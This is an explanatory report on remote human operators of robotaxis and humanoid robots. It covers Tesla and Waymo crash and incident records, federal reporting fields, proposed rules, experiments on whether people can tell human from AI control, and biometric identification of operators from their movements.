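Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars were driving more than four million miles a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of labour a week, or less than 11 seconds per mile. A car travelling at 30 mph takes two minutes to cover a mile, so the agents could not have been driving the fleet remotely. But they would have had time to answer a request for advice every mile if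 each answer took only a few seconds. The staffing figures therefore support Waymo's claim that it doesn't rely on remote drivers, but they don't show how often its cars rely on advice.

### Three Tesla crashes

Tesla's crash reports describe three collisions during remote operation. The first two happened in Austin, Texas, in cars carrying a safety monitor (an employee who supervises the car from inside) but no passengers.

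In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street and would not go forward, so its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left across the street, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla reported a minor injury that did not require hospitalization.

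In January 2026, another safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and struck a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the left front fender and tire (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*). Both cars crashed at speeds below the 10 mph limit that Tesla later described to Markey, though the limit may have reduced the damage.

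The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, with no passenger in the car. The robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end residential road and was receiving remote support to leave when it went onto a grassy slope. As the operator "continued to recover the vehicle", it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing minor damage. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* treats this as the operator driving the car into the stump.

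That is the most natural reading of Tesla's account, but the wording leaves some doubt. Tesla wrote that it was supporting the ADS remotely when the car went onto the slope, which could mean the software was still steering. The operator might then have recovered the car by steering it directly or by sending the short "nudge" commands that Tesla lists separately. The two Austin accounts are clearer because Tesla states in both that the operator took over.

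Crash reports leave out remote interventions that ended safely, so every intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, as Electrek noted. Three crashes show that remote driving can cause harm at low speed, but no one outside Tesla can calculate the risk without knowing how many times its operators took control.

### How the federal form records control

For almost a year, the public federal data did not show that people had been driving in the two Austin crashes. Under a NHTSA order, companies file crash reports that contain coded fields and a written narrative. Tesla redacted every narrative as confidential business information, arguing that competitors could use them to judge its progress and that disclosure would harm it financially. In May 2026, it released the narratives for all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported by then.

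Without the narrative, the July crash looked like an automated car hitting a fixed object at 8 mph, and a reader would probably have blamed the software. The full text, which Tesla had kept secret, attributed the steering to a person. Tesla's secrecy had also hidden evidence in its own favour, since the full text cleared the software in many other cases. Alvarez's list sorts the 17 crashes into eight in which another road user made contact with the Tesla, seven in which the Tesla made contact while the ADS was driving, and two with a remote operator.

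The narratives contain information about who was driving that the coded fields lack. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines one field as the most advanced automated system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until its end. If the ADS was driving and a person took over 20 seconds before impact, the correct entry is still "ADS". Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), a copy of the Houston record, lists the ADS as engaged, while its narrative describes a remote operator recovering the car. These entries are consistent because the field does not record who was steering at the moment of impact.

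The 30-second rule is meant to include crashes in which software drives a car into danger and a person takes over just before the collision. A narrower window would miss these crashes. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla for using a window of only five seconds in safety statistics for Full Self-Driving, a system it sells to drivers. The longer window catches more crashes that may involve automation, but its records are less useful for determining who was in control.

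Another field, "Driver / Operator Type", has a code for a remote person. Tesla first used it in the Houston report, after 21 reports that left the field blank or listed someone in the vehicle. NHTSA's definition covers someone outside the vehicle who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance", so an agent who only answers a question could get the same code as an operator who steers the car. Electrek read Tesla's use of the code more narrowly, as telling the government that a remote person was driving. NHTSA also had a code for a combination of in-vehicle and remote people, which would have fitted both Austin crashes.

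The form is even less useful for identifying the individual. It has fields for the "operating entity" and the software version, although a company can claim that the version is confidential, and NHTSA removes details that might identify a person. An investigator might learn from a report that a person was involved and which company was operating the car, but would need the company's session records to find out whose account sent the commands.

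The companies write the narratives themselves, and NHTSA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified. In a June 2026 report on another Austin crash, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but coded the car's movement as "Backing". The public record doesn't show which entry is right.

### The school bus in Austin

Companies that use only remote assistance told Markey that their vehicles would refuse unsafe advice. His office cited a Waymo incident in Austin as a reason to doubt this. No crash occurred, so crash reports alone would not have revealed the incident. The best public account is the NTSB's preliminary document, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

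At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped in this situation.

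The agent's answer was wrong, and the car moved after receiving it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In its account, it does not explain why the agent answered "No", what images the agent saw or how old they were. It also does not establish whether the software had its own reasons to proceed, or whether the car would have waited after a "Yes". Markey's office writes that the car passed the bus after "relying on" incorrect information. That is a likely explanation, but it goes slightly beyond this evidence.

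Markey's office also asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or had received late information because of a slow connection. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in Michigan. Waymo's foreign-licensed agents work in the Philippines and its US connections are faster, but an agent in the US can still misread a school bus.

The incident shows a limit of the promised safeguard. Advice may have the most influence when the software is least able to check it. If sensors detect a cyclist in a suggested path, the software has independent evidence that the advice is unsafe and can reject it. If the software requests advice because it cannot detect whether a bus's signals are active, it has much less evidence with which to reject a wrong answer.

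The Austin incident was one of several. In October 2025, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses, and in December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB later began investigating another passing on March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. An agent did not necessarily contribute to all of these incidents. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reported that the NTSB's detailed report would take one to two years.

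A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows why the timing of human involvement matters. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and struck a student who had crossed quickly from between stopped vehicles. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that an agent, also in Novi, called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the curb. The article does not describe the agent as having any part in the collision, but a record noting only that the incident involved remote assistance could suggest that they did.

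### Proposed rules for remote operators

California requires training for remote staff, and Zoox told Markey that it follows those requirements. Zoox also operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and imposes its own training and reporting duties. But no industry-wide federal standard sets qualifications or delay limits for remote operators.

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on March 31 to investigate the companies' practices. The senator accepted that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may add a useful layer of protection. Markey's office also announced plans for a bill on operators' location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting. It would go beyond the AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in January and which, according to the office, would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stops and certain injuries. Data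 on stops could show how often cars get stuck, but not whether software or a person got them moving again.

In their June letter, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage and fleet size, and to include incidents without a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. Their list did not include the number of remote interventions or a record of who was controlling the vehicle at impact. Adding those two items would address the main gaps in the Tesla and Waymo cases, but it would not settle liability.

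The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a state bill that would set requirements for remote assistants, drivers, emergency procedures and data management, enforced by civil penalties. A draft federal bill could limit such rules by barring states from regulating automated vehicles whose makers have filed with NHTSA a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. However, Smart Cities Dive reported that states might keep some powers over vehicles already in use.

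In July 2026, the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). That month, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reported that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years. A police officer cannot get in and steer one of these vehicles if it gets stuck, so remote help may become more important. A rule that vehicles must stop for school buses would apply to them too, but it would not by itself require a company to record whether a person had told the vehicle to go.

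## Can people tell human control from AI control by watching?

Someone without a label or log to check, like the plumber who meets NEO in a hallway, can only watch the robot and perhaps talk to it or touch it. Researchers study how well people can judge this way using versions of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge try to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In a nonverbal Turing test, the judge relies on movement, gaze or touch. In recent experiments with robots that talk or walk, people did little better than guessing, though they did better in some tests of simpler movements.

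Accuracy can mislead in these tests. A judge who calls every robot AI-operated gets all the AI-operated ones right, and scores 50 percent overall if humans operate half the robots. People can tell the difference only if they answer "human" more often when a human is operating the robot than when an AI is.

### Handshakes, gazes and button presses

In the handshake tests, a participant holds a stylus that moves along a single line and judges whether a person or an algorithm is shaking it. Prasad, Stock-Homburg and Peters (2021), in *Human-Robot Handshaking*, report that participants could almost always recognise a human in the plain version, so researchers made it harder by adding noise to the human's movement or by blending human and computed forces. They could rank algorithms with the noisy version, where one that recorded the participant's own movement and played it back did much better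 than one that imitated the action of muscles. Prasad and colleagues caution that nobody has shown how well such tests would work on more complex robots.

In other touch experiments, people have mistaken a machine for a human partner. The review *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* describes an experiment by Reed and Peshkin in which participants turned a two-handled crank to reach a target. A hidden motor did the partner's share of the work, while an accomplice of the researchers posed as the partner. Ten of 11 participants thought they were working with a person. The accomplice's presence gave them good reason to think so, regardless of what they felt through the handle.

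*For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot* compared two kinds of program with human partners. Participants recognised simple guidance along a set path as robotic, but could not tell a more responsive robot partner from a human one. Their ratings of the responsive robot and the human were both spread almost evenly between "robot" and "human", perhaps because they felt every partner through the same robotic interface.

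Gaze experiments have mostly studied what makes an agent seem human. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, a virtual character followed the participant's gaze between zero and six times out of six, and the participant judged whether a person or a computer was behind it. A computer always controlled the character, so the experiment could not measure whether people recognise a real human. *Inferring Interactivity From Gaze Patterns During Triadic Person-Object-Agent Interactions* found that people could tell agents that responded to their gaze from agents that did not, apparently in part by intuition. That skill would help people detect a recording, but it would not distinguish a human from a program that also responds to gaze.

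Timing alone can give some information about who controls a robot. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), each participant sat beside iCub, a humanoid robot, and both responded to signals on a screen by pressing buttons. Either a second participant in another room or a program controlled iCub's presses. The program's reaction times varied within the human range but were not distributed as a human's would be. Participants had only the timing of the presses to go by, according to *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, an account by IIT, the Italian institute where the team worked.

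Participants detected the human at a rate above chance, but they could not tell when the program was pressing the buttons. These results are compatible, since people may notice something human in real human timing and still find nothing in the program's timing that reveals it as a program. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to expose an AI, because the program passed without copying the human pattern exactly.

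People can tell human control from AI control more accurately when the program has a noticeable flaw. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* tested a mirror game in virtual reality, in which one partner leads with movements and the other follows. Participants correctly identified their partner as human or artificial in about 74 percent of interactions. The artificial partner could not sustain rapid changes of speed, and participants' errors were statistically linked to differences in acceleration. The researchers suspect that participants noticed this weakness. A better model might remove it. Accuracy varied widely between participants, with two always right and six wrong most of the time.

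### The IVO experiment

Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, ran a fuller test with IVO, a two-armed robot. They told 34 participants in Barcelona that they would meet a robot run by either a human or an AI. Each participant asked IVO for information about a university building in two interactions and decided whether to hand it a package in two others. IVO stayed in place in one interaction of each kind and moved around in the other. Half the participants met only the human-operated robot, and half met only the AI-operated one, which used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI.

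After each interaction, participants said whether the operator was a human or an AI. They were right in 71 of 136 judgments (52.2 percent). Guessing would do at least that well about a third of the time (p = 0.334).

| Actual operator | Participant answered "human" | Participant answered "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 18 | 50 |
| AI | 15 | 53 |

Participants answered "AI" in 103 of the 136 cases. They gave that answer for 78 percent of the AI-operated interactions and 74 percent of the human-operated ones. The gap is only four percentage points, so the 78 percent is little evidence that they could tell AI control from human control.

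Hriscu and colleagues found that participants misidentified human operators significantly more often than AI operators. This reflects the general preference for answering "AI" and does not show that an AI is easier to recognise. The same preference could explain why greater confidence went with higher accuracy for the AI operator and lower accuracy for the human one, if participants who answered "AI" were also more confident.

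It also weakens the paper's conclusion that the AI's made-up answers clearly revealed it as an AI. In eight interactions, the AI answered a question its documents did not cover when it should have said it didn't know. Participants identified it correctly in six of these, or 75 percent. They identified the AI at least that often overall, so these errors did not measurably help them.

Each participant made four of the 136 judgments, all about the same type of operator, so the judgments were not independent. A participant who decided early that IVO was an AI may have repeated that answer. The statistical test assumed the judgments were independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Even on that assumption, the data are compatible with a true accuracy from about 44 to 61 percent. The experiment rules out an obvious difference between the two operators, but people may still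 have a modest ability to tell them apart.

The design also removed several cues that a real avatar robot might provide. Both operators sent text to the same synthetic voice and triggered the same movement modules, so IVO's arm would have moved in the same way whoever was in charge. Participants were therefore judging the wording and timing of the replies. The researchers also delayed the AI's replies to imitate typing, by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, or about 13 seconds for a 40-character reply.

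The human operators had to stick to the same document as the AI. They seemed even more formal than the AI, and some participants wondered whether someone had told the operators to act like an AI. An operator who spoke in their own voice and chatted freely might have been much easier to recognise.

### Short clips and a walking robot

Many people will first see a humanoid robot in a video. For *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) built Ghost-in-the-Loop, which lets either a person or an AI control the voice, face and gestures of a Unitree G1 humanoid. The AI used a cloned voice so that the robot sounded like the same person in both conditions, and the robot's face appeared on the same screen. Fifty people recruited online watched eight clips of about 5 to 40 seconds and rated each from -10 (AI) to 10 (human).

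The average ratings for human and AI control differed by 0.34 points. Viewers may have been unable to tell the two apart, or the experiment may have been too small to show that they could, so the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 2 points in either direction. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from -0.98 to 1.67, inside those limits, and the test was significant (p = 0.021).

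This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, but it applies to averages. An average could hide a few perceptive viewers if others mistook human control for AI control and vice versa. The 2-point limit, a tenth of the whole scale, is also a judgment about how large a difference matters. Eight clips are a small sample of what an operator or an AI might do, so other clips could be easier to tell apart.

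Meeting a robot in person did little to help people tell who controlled it in an experiment at Disney Research. Christen, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation*, trained a model to imitate an expert operator's gamepad commands. Their two-legged robot, 66 centimetres tall, followed people around and looked at them. Twenty Disney employees who had never interacted with it met it four times for 30 seconds each, twice under the operator's control and twice under the model's. The operator pretended to work the controls when the model was in charge.

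Participants said "operator" in 55 percent of the human-controlled trials and 46 percent of the autonomous ones, so they were right slightly more than half the time in both. The nine-point gap comes from only about 40 trials of each kind. Unlike the people who met IVO, participants did not favour either answer. The same software turned the operator's and the model's choices into steps and head movements, so the robot's gait was the same in both conditions and could not help participants tell who was in control.

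### The power of being told

People's answers depend heavily on what they believe beforehand. In *React to This (RTT)*, Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) propose a test in which a judge interacts with a character for one minute without speech. An AI passes if most judges think a person is operating it. Their first trial used no AI. Instead, a hidden person used face and body tracking to control six characters on a large television, including a human, a penguin, a robot and a banana. The researchers told all 20 participants that the characters were autonomous.

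Eight participants nevertheless suspected that a person was operating at least one character, while nine believed that all six were autonomous. The real human would have failed by the test's own standard. The trial included no autonomous characters for comparison, so eight out of 20 is not a detection rate. Some participants might also have suspected an operator behind a program, and the false instructions gave everyone a reason not to suspect one.

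The participants had instructions to find out what each character could and could not do, and together they started 1,111 exchanges. They raised their arms to see if a character would copy them, pretended to poke it, made exaggerated faces and tried to peel the banana. Nearly half still did not detect the human operator. Suspicion also varied with the characters' appearance. Four people suspected that a person controlled the human character, but nobody suspected this of the banana or the sixth character, a toilet, although all the characters were under the same kind of human control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low expectations made these two objects easier to accept as autonomous.

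It is just as easy to make people mistake a program for a human operator. In *Physical embodiment can produce robot operator's pseudo presence* (2015), researchers told eight participants that a person they had just met was listening through a robot, then had them describe a gadget to it. The robot was actually run by a simple program that made it nod and play a recorded acknowledgement whenever the speaker paused for 0.6 seconds after talking for more than two seconds. All eight believed the person was listening.

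The researchers then told the participants that the robot was autonomous and had them talk to it again. These participants felt more strongly that the person was in the room than eight others who had only met the robot as an autonomous machine. The effect did not appear when participants heard a voice with no robot present. *Teleoperated or autonomous?* (2016) reports the same pattern from a series of experiments and attributes it to people's belief that they had earlier talked to an operator, whether or not they had.

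This suggests that if an AI takes over an avatar robot from a doctor, a patient who has already talked to the doctor through the robot may still feel the doctor's presence. However, the experiment involved few people and very short conversations, and it measured a feeling that persisted even when participants knew the robot was autonomous.

A label can also change how people treat a robot. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 people teach a humanoid to rearrange boxes and towers of cans. A person always controlled the robot, but the researchers told about half the participants that it was autonomous. Those who knew about the operator used an average of 205 words to instruct the robot, compared with 73 in the other group. They also believed more strongly that it had followed their gaze.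 So if a company mislabels its robot, customers may see what the label led them to expect.

### Timing, naturalness and consistency

Participants in these experiments could usually explain their answers, but their explanations often conflicted. The clearest example with IVO was slow replies, which participants gave as a reason for 70 of their 103 "AI" answers (68 percent) and 20 of their 33 "human" answers (61 percent). Because these proportions are similar, slowness did little to distinguish the "AI" answers from the "human" ones.

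Reaction time was no more reliable a cue in the React to This trial. Some participants thought the quickest characters must have an operator, while one took short reaction times as a sign of autonomy. Another thought the characters' reaction times were too uniform to be human, although a human was producing them. Network problems caused some of the delays. When a robot has a remote operator, a pause may come from the operator, the connection or the robot, and an AI's developer can add pauses on purpose.

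Viewers of the Ghost-in-the-Loop clips also relied on how natural the robot seemed, and tended to attribute stiff timing and repetitive movements to an AI. But teleoperation can make a person look unnatural, because the robot reproduces only the movements its sensors capture and its joints allow. One participant in the React to This trial made this mistake, ruling out human control because some of the behaviour looked unnatural.

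Viewers in Ghost-in-the-Loop who looked for mismatches between speech, face and gesture could not, on average, tell human control from AI control. Such mismatches seem a more promising cue because an AI may generate each of the three with a separate model, as the AI in Ghost-in-the-Loop did. However, the system also captured the human operator's voice, face and upper body separately, so a delay in any of them could put a real person's smile out of step with their words.

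*Building a robotic self* points out that Turing-style tests have a basic limit because they measure how human a machine seems to a judge. Similarly, a witness who reports that a robot "moved like a person" is describing an impression, which may be sincere and detailed but still be poor evidence of who was operating the robot.

### Do people notice a handover?

Most of these experiments used one controller throughout each interaction. Real systems may switch between an AI and a person mid-conversation. A switch could be easier to detect than steady AI control, because the observer can compare the robot's behaviour before and after. It could also be harder to detect, if people stop looking for an AI once they decide they are talking to a person.

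In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) studied conversations in which control of an on-screen character switched between AI and a human. The character listened and gave short responses. When the conversation flagged, for example because the user had been silent for more than four seconds, the system prompted a remote operator to take over. The operator said something brief to revive the conversation and then handed control back.

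Twenty people talked to this system for eight minutes each. The operator took over a median of 4.5 times per conversation, speaking for about three seconds at a time, and never took over in four of the conversations. Separate groups of 20 talked to a fully autonomous version and to a human operator speaking through the character.

The experiment did not measure whether people notice a handover unprompted. The researchers had told participants that an operator might take over. They also altered the operator's voice to sound like the character's, but the change was still obvious. Their questionnaire included the statement "The agent was fully autonomous", but they left the answers out of their analysis.

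Participants rated the mixed system about as natural and well timed as the autonomous one, with no statistically significant difference. People can notice a switch without minding it, so similar ratings don't show that the takeovers went unnoticed. They did not go unnoticed, since 16 participants experienced them and then rated their frequency and timing.

*Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which users talked to an operator through a robot and still felt the operator's presence when the researchers inserted autonomous dialogue in the middle. This suggests that an AI could fill gaps in a human conversation without users losing that feeling. But users can feel that an operator is present without believing that the operator spoke every sentence.

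A direct test would match the human and AI voices, switch control without warning and ask participants to mark the moment they thought control changed. It would also need sessions with no switch, to measure how often people report a switch that never happened. Ghost-in-the-Loop can switch controllers while keeping the same face and voice, so it could support such a test, but its first experiment compared clips of human control with clips of AI control.

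### Physical work and trained observers

Short clips and conversations reveal little about physical work, where a controller has to deal with awkward objects and its own mistakes. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, tested a robot for about an hour with each of 20 people who were building and painting a wooden birdhouse. The robot brought them tools and materials and took back what they no longer needed. A policy trained on a hidden operator's handovers determined when and where the robot should move.

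Afterwards, 13 participants guessed that the robot was autonomous, three guessed that a person was teleoperating it, and four were unsure. Those who guessed it was autonomous pointed to errors they thought a human would have avoided. The three who guessed teleoperation had noticed the robot responding to their gaze and collaborating about as well as a person. The policy used the positions of points on the upper body, including the face, but had no separate measure of gaze.

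The 13 correct answers out of 20 don't establish that participants could recognize AI control, because Tian and colleagues report guesses only for the autonomous robot. If participants tended to answer "autonomous" whatever they saw, as people did with IVO, they would have scored well without being able to tell the difference. Errors are also an uncertain sign of AI control. People operating Tesla's robotaxis hit a fence and a barricade, and NEO nearly fell over during a press test while a person was controlling it.

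The experiment does suggest that longer observation could help. The researchers compared the policy with the operator's earlier sessions, in which 20 different people did the same job. The operator more often gave and took objects in a single handover, and adjusted the place and timing of handovers to each person over the hour. The policy treated everyone the same throughout. Participants rated the operator's sessions higher for fluency, trust and the robot's intelligence, but rated the robot as no more humanlike. They were responding to a real difference in the work, much of which a 30-second clip from the beginning would have missed.

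Skilled hand movements may give observers fewer cues. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), 22 evaluators saw pairs of clips, one from a human demonstrator and one from a trained agent, and tried to pick the human. When the task was turning a pen within the hand, they often found no reliable cue, and the best agents fooled them nearly half the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. Developers had designed these agents to move like people, so a policy trained only to finish the task might be easier to recognise.

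None of these experiments tested professional robot operators or people trained to spot an AI. The hints about whether expertise helps are mixed. With IVO, people more familiar with chatbots were slightly more accurate, but knowledge of robotics made no clear difference, and nobody improved noticeably over the four interactions. In the Disney experiment, three participants with more experience of robots worked out tricks for identifying the model. For example, they noticed that the model would not follow them while they were outside the area covered by the motion-tracking cameras.

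That trick depended on knowing how the system sensed people, not on the style of its movements. A trained observer might find similar weaknesses in other robots by standing in a blind spot or moving an object out of view. But this works only if the human operator can see something that the AI cannot. The operator of an avatar robot may be in another city, looking through the same cameras as the AI, and would lose sight of the observer or object at the same moment.

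## Can software recognise an operator from the robot's movements?

The people who met IVO had only their impressions to rely on, but software can compare a robot's exact movements with earlier recordings. When a small group of known operators does a familiar task, software can recognise which of them is in control far more often than guessing would. There is much weaker evidence that it can tell whether a person is in control at all. A program that matches movements to a list of operators may pick one of them even when an AI is moving the robot.

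*I Did It My Way* (Bonaci, Alva and colleagues, 2015) calls a person's characteristic way of moving a remote robot an "operator signature". It is a behavioural biometric, a measurable habit that can help identify someone. Bonaci and colleagues were mainly interested in remote surgery, where a hospital or court might want to know who was operating and how well. A login checks an operator's identity only at the start of a session, so an intruder could take over afterwards. Continuous authentication addresses this by checking the operator's movements throughout.

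### Matching gestures to a person

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*, tested such a system on ten people in virtual reality. Each person moved a virtual ring from peg to peg, a simplified version of an exercise for surgeons, using a hand controller that pushed back. They practised 10 to 15 times and then did the task five times. Sixty times a second, the system recorded ten numbers that together described the ring's velocity, orientation and the force on it.

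The researchers split each run into three gestures: carrying the ring to the next peg, inserting it and pulling it out. They fitted a hidden Markov model to each person's version of each gesture. Such a model treats a gesture as a series of hidden states, each of which makes some measurements more likely than others. For example, one person might slow down well before the peg and another only at the last moment, so the most likely speed at a given point would differ between their models. Four states per gesture worked best.

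To check who is operating, the software takes a moving window of the latest one, three or five seconds of data. It looks for the path through each person's states that best explains the measurements, and updates the score of the best path with every new measurement:

ψⱼ(t) = maxᵢ [ψᵢ(t − 1) + log aᵢⱼ] + log bⱼ(oₜ)

Here ψⱼ(t) is the best score for any path that ends in state j at time t, aᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and bⱼ(oₜ) measures how well state j predicts the new measurement oₜ. The gestures must occur in the right order, and all those in a window must come from the same person's models. The software names the person whose models give the highest score.

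Yan and colleagues trained the models on all but one of each person's runs and tested them on the remaining run. They repeated the test on existing recordings of people doing three surgical tasks with a da Vinci robot.

| Task | People | 1-second window | 3-second window | 5-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring in virtual reality | 10 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Suturing | 7 | 93% | 94% | 95% |
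| Passing a needle | 2 | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Tying a knot | 5 | 81% | 84% | 85% |

The 92 percent for needle passing is less impressive because guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent in the ring task. The averages also don't show how much accuracy varied between people. With one-second windows, the software recognised one participant in the ring task 94 percent of the time and another only 47 percent.

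To simulate an intruder taking over, the researchers joined the first half of one person's run to the second half of another's. With one-second windows in the ring task, the second person's score overtook the first's after an average of 0.49 seconds. With five-second windows this took 2.35 seconds, because the longer window still held data from the first person.

This test was easier than detecting a real intruder in one important way, because the software already had models of both people. A stranger would have no model that could score higher than the operator's, so the system would need to reject anyone whose score fell below a set minimum. Yan and colleagues did not report how often such a rule would catch strangers or reject the real operator. They expected real attacks to be easier to detect because malicious movements would differ more from normal ones. But they also assumed that the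 attacker wanted to stay unnoticed, which would give them good reason to move normally.

An attacker could also record the real operator's commands and play them back. Yan and colleagues acknowledged that their method would accept the recording, since the movements are the operator's own. They suggested looking for commands that repeat too closely, because people almost never make a movement exactly the same way twice.

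### The robot inherits the style

Yan and colleagues analysed the operator's commands. An investigator may not have those, but the robot's own joint readings can be enough. In *Robot Behavior-Based User Authentication for Motion-Controlled Robotic Systems*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2021) used joint readings to reconstruct the path of a robot arm's tip, and verified the arm's users with 95 percent accuracy.

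Qi (2024), in *Securing Teleoperated Robot*, measured how much of a person's movement style is lost between their hand and the robot. Ten students steered a robot arm with their hand movements, writing the letters "LW" in the air 30 times in their own style and tracing a set version 30 times. The software compared each new path with earlier ones, stretching or compressing them in time to allow for differences in speed, and chose the person whose paths were most similar.

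The software identified the writer from the robot arm's movements 95 percent of the time in free writing and 80 percent in tracing. It identified the writer from the movements of the writer's hand 98 percent of the time in free writing and 90 percent in tracing. The arm's movements therefore preserved most of the information that identified the operator, but lost more of it when the task dictated the path. Operators may be harder to identify in a factory job with a fixed route than in a household chore, where each can choose how to reach for a cup.

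### Newer evidence from headsets

More recent and much larger studies identify people from the movements of VR headsets and hand controllers, which remote operators of robots such as NEO also use. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that distinguished 55,541 players of the game Beat Saber with up to 94 percent accuracy. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 papers, points out that accuracy means little without the number of candidates. For example, 50 percent accuracy is remarkable with 55,000 people but no better than guessing with two.

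Results for robot operators are less striking. *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion* (Wang, 2026) lists a study of 35 people teleoperating a robot in VR, in which the best accuracy was 80 percent. That is far above chance but would still mean many mistakes in daily use.

Recognising someone on another day is harder than recognising them later in the same session. Yan and colleagues collected each person's ring-task data on a single day. Frizzo and colleagues trained models on data from 71 people playing a game, then tested the models on a different part of the game played on another day. The models were more accurate with acceleration data than with position data, and improved when given more of a session. Frizzo and colleagues also cite a field study in which accuracy fell from 86 to 71 percent over time, and a 2025 study that reached 78.5 percent when identifying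 people across five games. A company would therefore have to keep updating its operators' profiles, and an intruder who gained access to that process could train the system to accept the intruder's own movements.

Staff turnover is a smaller problem. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) describes a model that learns to judge how similar two movement samples are, so a company could add a new operator from reference recordings without retraining the model.

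### An hour of monitoring

Suppose a system checks a legitimate operator once a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 percent of checks. At 3,600 checks an hour, the operator would set off 36 false alarms an hour. A company with 100 operators working eight hours each would get 28,800 a day. If intrusions were rare, almost every alarm would be false. Even a 1 percent error rate is optimistic compared with the results of Yan and colleagues' ring task, where identification from one-second windows of data was wrong 30 percent of the time.

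The system can greatly reduce false alarms by combining windows, for example by raising an alarm only after three suspicious windows in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the operator would set off a false alarm about once in 280 hours. But the system would catch intruders more slowly. If each window had a 70 percent chance of exposing an intruder, the chance of an alarm within the first three seconds would be only 34 percent.

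But errors in neighbouring windows are not independent. Yan and colleagues moved their window forward by one measurement at a time, so neighbouring one-second windows in the ring task shared 59 of their 60 measurements. Errors in windows that don't overlap can also share a cause, because an operator who is tired, has changed chairs or is handling an unfamiliar object may move unusually for a minute at a time. If the 36 errors came in three runs of 12 seconds each, the three-in-a-row rule would still produce three false alarms in that hour.

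Yan and colleagues' results show that the benefit of more data can run out quickly. In the ring task, lengthening the window from one second to three raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points, but extending it to five added less than a quarter of a point. This also matters in court, where an expert who treated every window as new evidence could claim near-certainty about who was operating the robot when the whole case rested on one unusual minute.

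### Telling a person from a machine

Software needs examples of both human and machine control to decide whether a person is in control at all. Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, separated human from "non-human" driving with 99.4 to 99.9 percent accuracy. Their human examples came from 556 recorded trips through a junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A computer generated the non-human examples by breaking norms it had inferred from those drivers, such as slowing down near a red light.

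No automated car took part, so the result does not show that software can recognise one. The simulated cars could switch from hard braking to strong acceleration within half a second, which real drivers do not do. Sohani and colleagues suspected that much of the task was too easy. A cautious robotaxi that follows the usual norms might well pass as human in their test.

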